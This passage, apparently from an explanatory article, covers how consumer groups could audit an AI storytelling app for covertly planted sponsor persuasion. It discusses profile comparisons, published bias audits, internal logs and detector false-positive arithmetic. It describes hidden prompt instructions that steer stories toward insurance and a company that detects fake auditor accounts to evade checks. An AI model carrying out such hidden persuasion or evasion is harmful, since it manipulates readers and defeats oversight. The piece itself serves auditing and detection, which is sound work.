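If the app included insurance in 10 per cent of stories for one profile and 30 per cent for the other, about 62 stories per profile would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 5 and 10 per cent, the same chance of detection would require about 435 stories per profile.

A difference could still have an innocent explanation, since a reader with a frail father will naturally get more stories about care, and some of those will mention insurance. The group should therefore also check how often insurance solves the problem in the stories about care, compared with other solutions such as a public carer or a helpful brother. It could then give the same profile directly to the model behind the app, if it knows which one that is. If insurance solves the problem in 2 of 50 stories from the model and 30 of 50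 from the app, the app company has probably added an instruction. This comparison would also detect an insurer's message that goes to every reader, which comparing profiles would miss.

### What audits have found so far

In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) audited bedtime stories by asking 16 models for a story for a daughter or a son, keeping everything else in the request the same. They repeated this with 12 narrators, such as a grandmother or an uncle, and 35 countries, and kept 62,873 stories. Stories for sons used 8.5 per cent more words about agency, such as being capable or in charge, and 6.7 per cent fewer about warmth and community.

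The rate of agency-related words rose from 32.1 to 34.9 per thousand. In a 150-word bedtime story, that is a difference of less than half a word, which no parent could notice from one copy. The study counted words from fixed lists to look for gender stereotypes, not hidden messages. It would be easier to spot a difference between two stories if insurance solved the problem in one and went unmentioned in the other.

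OpenAI has access to its own users' chats, so Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) could study real conversations in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They took the first message of each conversation and had the model answer it again as if the user had a different name. A language model then compared the answers. Of the 66 common tasks they studied, "write a story" had one of the highest rates of harmful gender stereotypes, above 2 per cent for an older model and below 1 per cent for the others. Some differences, such as giving a story a heroine when the user had a woman's name, showed up only across thousands of chats.

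Researchers have used similar methods outside fiction. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes fake users run by a language model, each with an invented age, gender, education, home town and political type. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varies whether a user mentions a political identity and, separately, whether they state an opinion, to show which affects the model's stance. An auditor of the reading app could do the same with the father's falls and a typed complaint about waiting lists. Neither study looked for a sponsor's message in a story.

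### The records an auditor would need

Audits that use invented readers can miss tailored persuasion. The insurer might target only customers with months of reading history or a particular postcode, and the company might recognise the fake accounts and send them harmless stories. An outside audit that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds a clear difference.

An auditor could learn much more from the company's internal records. For each story, the auditor would want the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, the reader data used, the model's version, and any rejected drafts with their scores. The auditor could then change one fact and run the request again, as OpenAI did with names. Any sponsorship contract would show whether someone had paid for the plot. Without such records, outsiders can't even tell which texts the software tailored, as with the Zurich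 team's Reddit comments.

The logs would also contain details that readers gave in confidence, such as the father's falls. Eloundou and colleagues handled a similar problem by removing personal details, having a language model calculate totals, and publishing examples only from public datasets. Alternatively, readers could volunteer their own copies and profiles. This wouldn't require the company's permission, but volunteers may differ from other readers, and their material wouldn't reveal the hidden instructions.

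### How many flagged stories would be real cases

Suppose that someone did build a detector for covertly persuasive stories. It catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. Both figures are assumptions, because nobody has measured such a detector on tailored fiction. If 1 story in 100 is covertly persuasive, 10,000 stories would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
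|---|---|---|---|
| Covertly persuasive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged stories, or about 15 per cent, are real cases. Most of the flags are errors because honest stories far outnumber the others, so a small error rate still produces many false flags. Someone who treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse five or six honest storytellers for each real case.

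Catching more of the real cases would barely increase the share of flagged stories that are tailored to persuade. A detector that missed none would raise that share to 17 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent, and cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 90 per cent. The best AI-text detectors may already have false-alarm rates that low, but they detect whether AI wrote a text, not whether it was tailored to persuade someone.

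The prevalence of covert persuasion matters just as much. The original detector's flags would be right 67 per cent of the time if 1 story in 10 were covertly persuasive, but less than 2 per cent of the time if 1 in 1,000 were. The consumer group would therefore do better to check stories from an app it has reason to suspect than to scan all the fiction it can find.

A second check can also help if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and their errors were unrelated, 81 real cases and about 25 honest stories would be flagged by both, and 77 per cent of those shared flags would be correct. Another text classifier would probably wrongly flag the same honest stories about insurance, so a search for the sponsor's contract would be a better second check.

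Even the original detector could help the group judge an app as a whole. If 3 in 10 of the app's stories carried the insurer's message, the detector would flag about 30 per cent of them, against 5 per cent for an app with no such stories. The group could see that something was wrong without knowing which flags were correct. If only 1 in 100 stories carried the message, the detector would flag 5.9 per cent. The group could distinguish that from 5 per cent only if it had first measured the false-alarm rate very precisely on stories of the same kind without the message.
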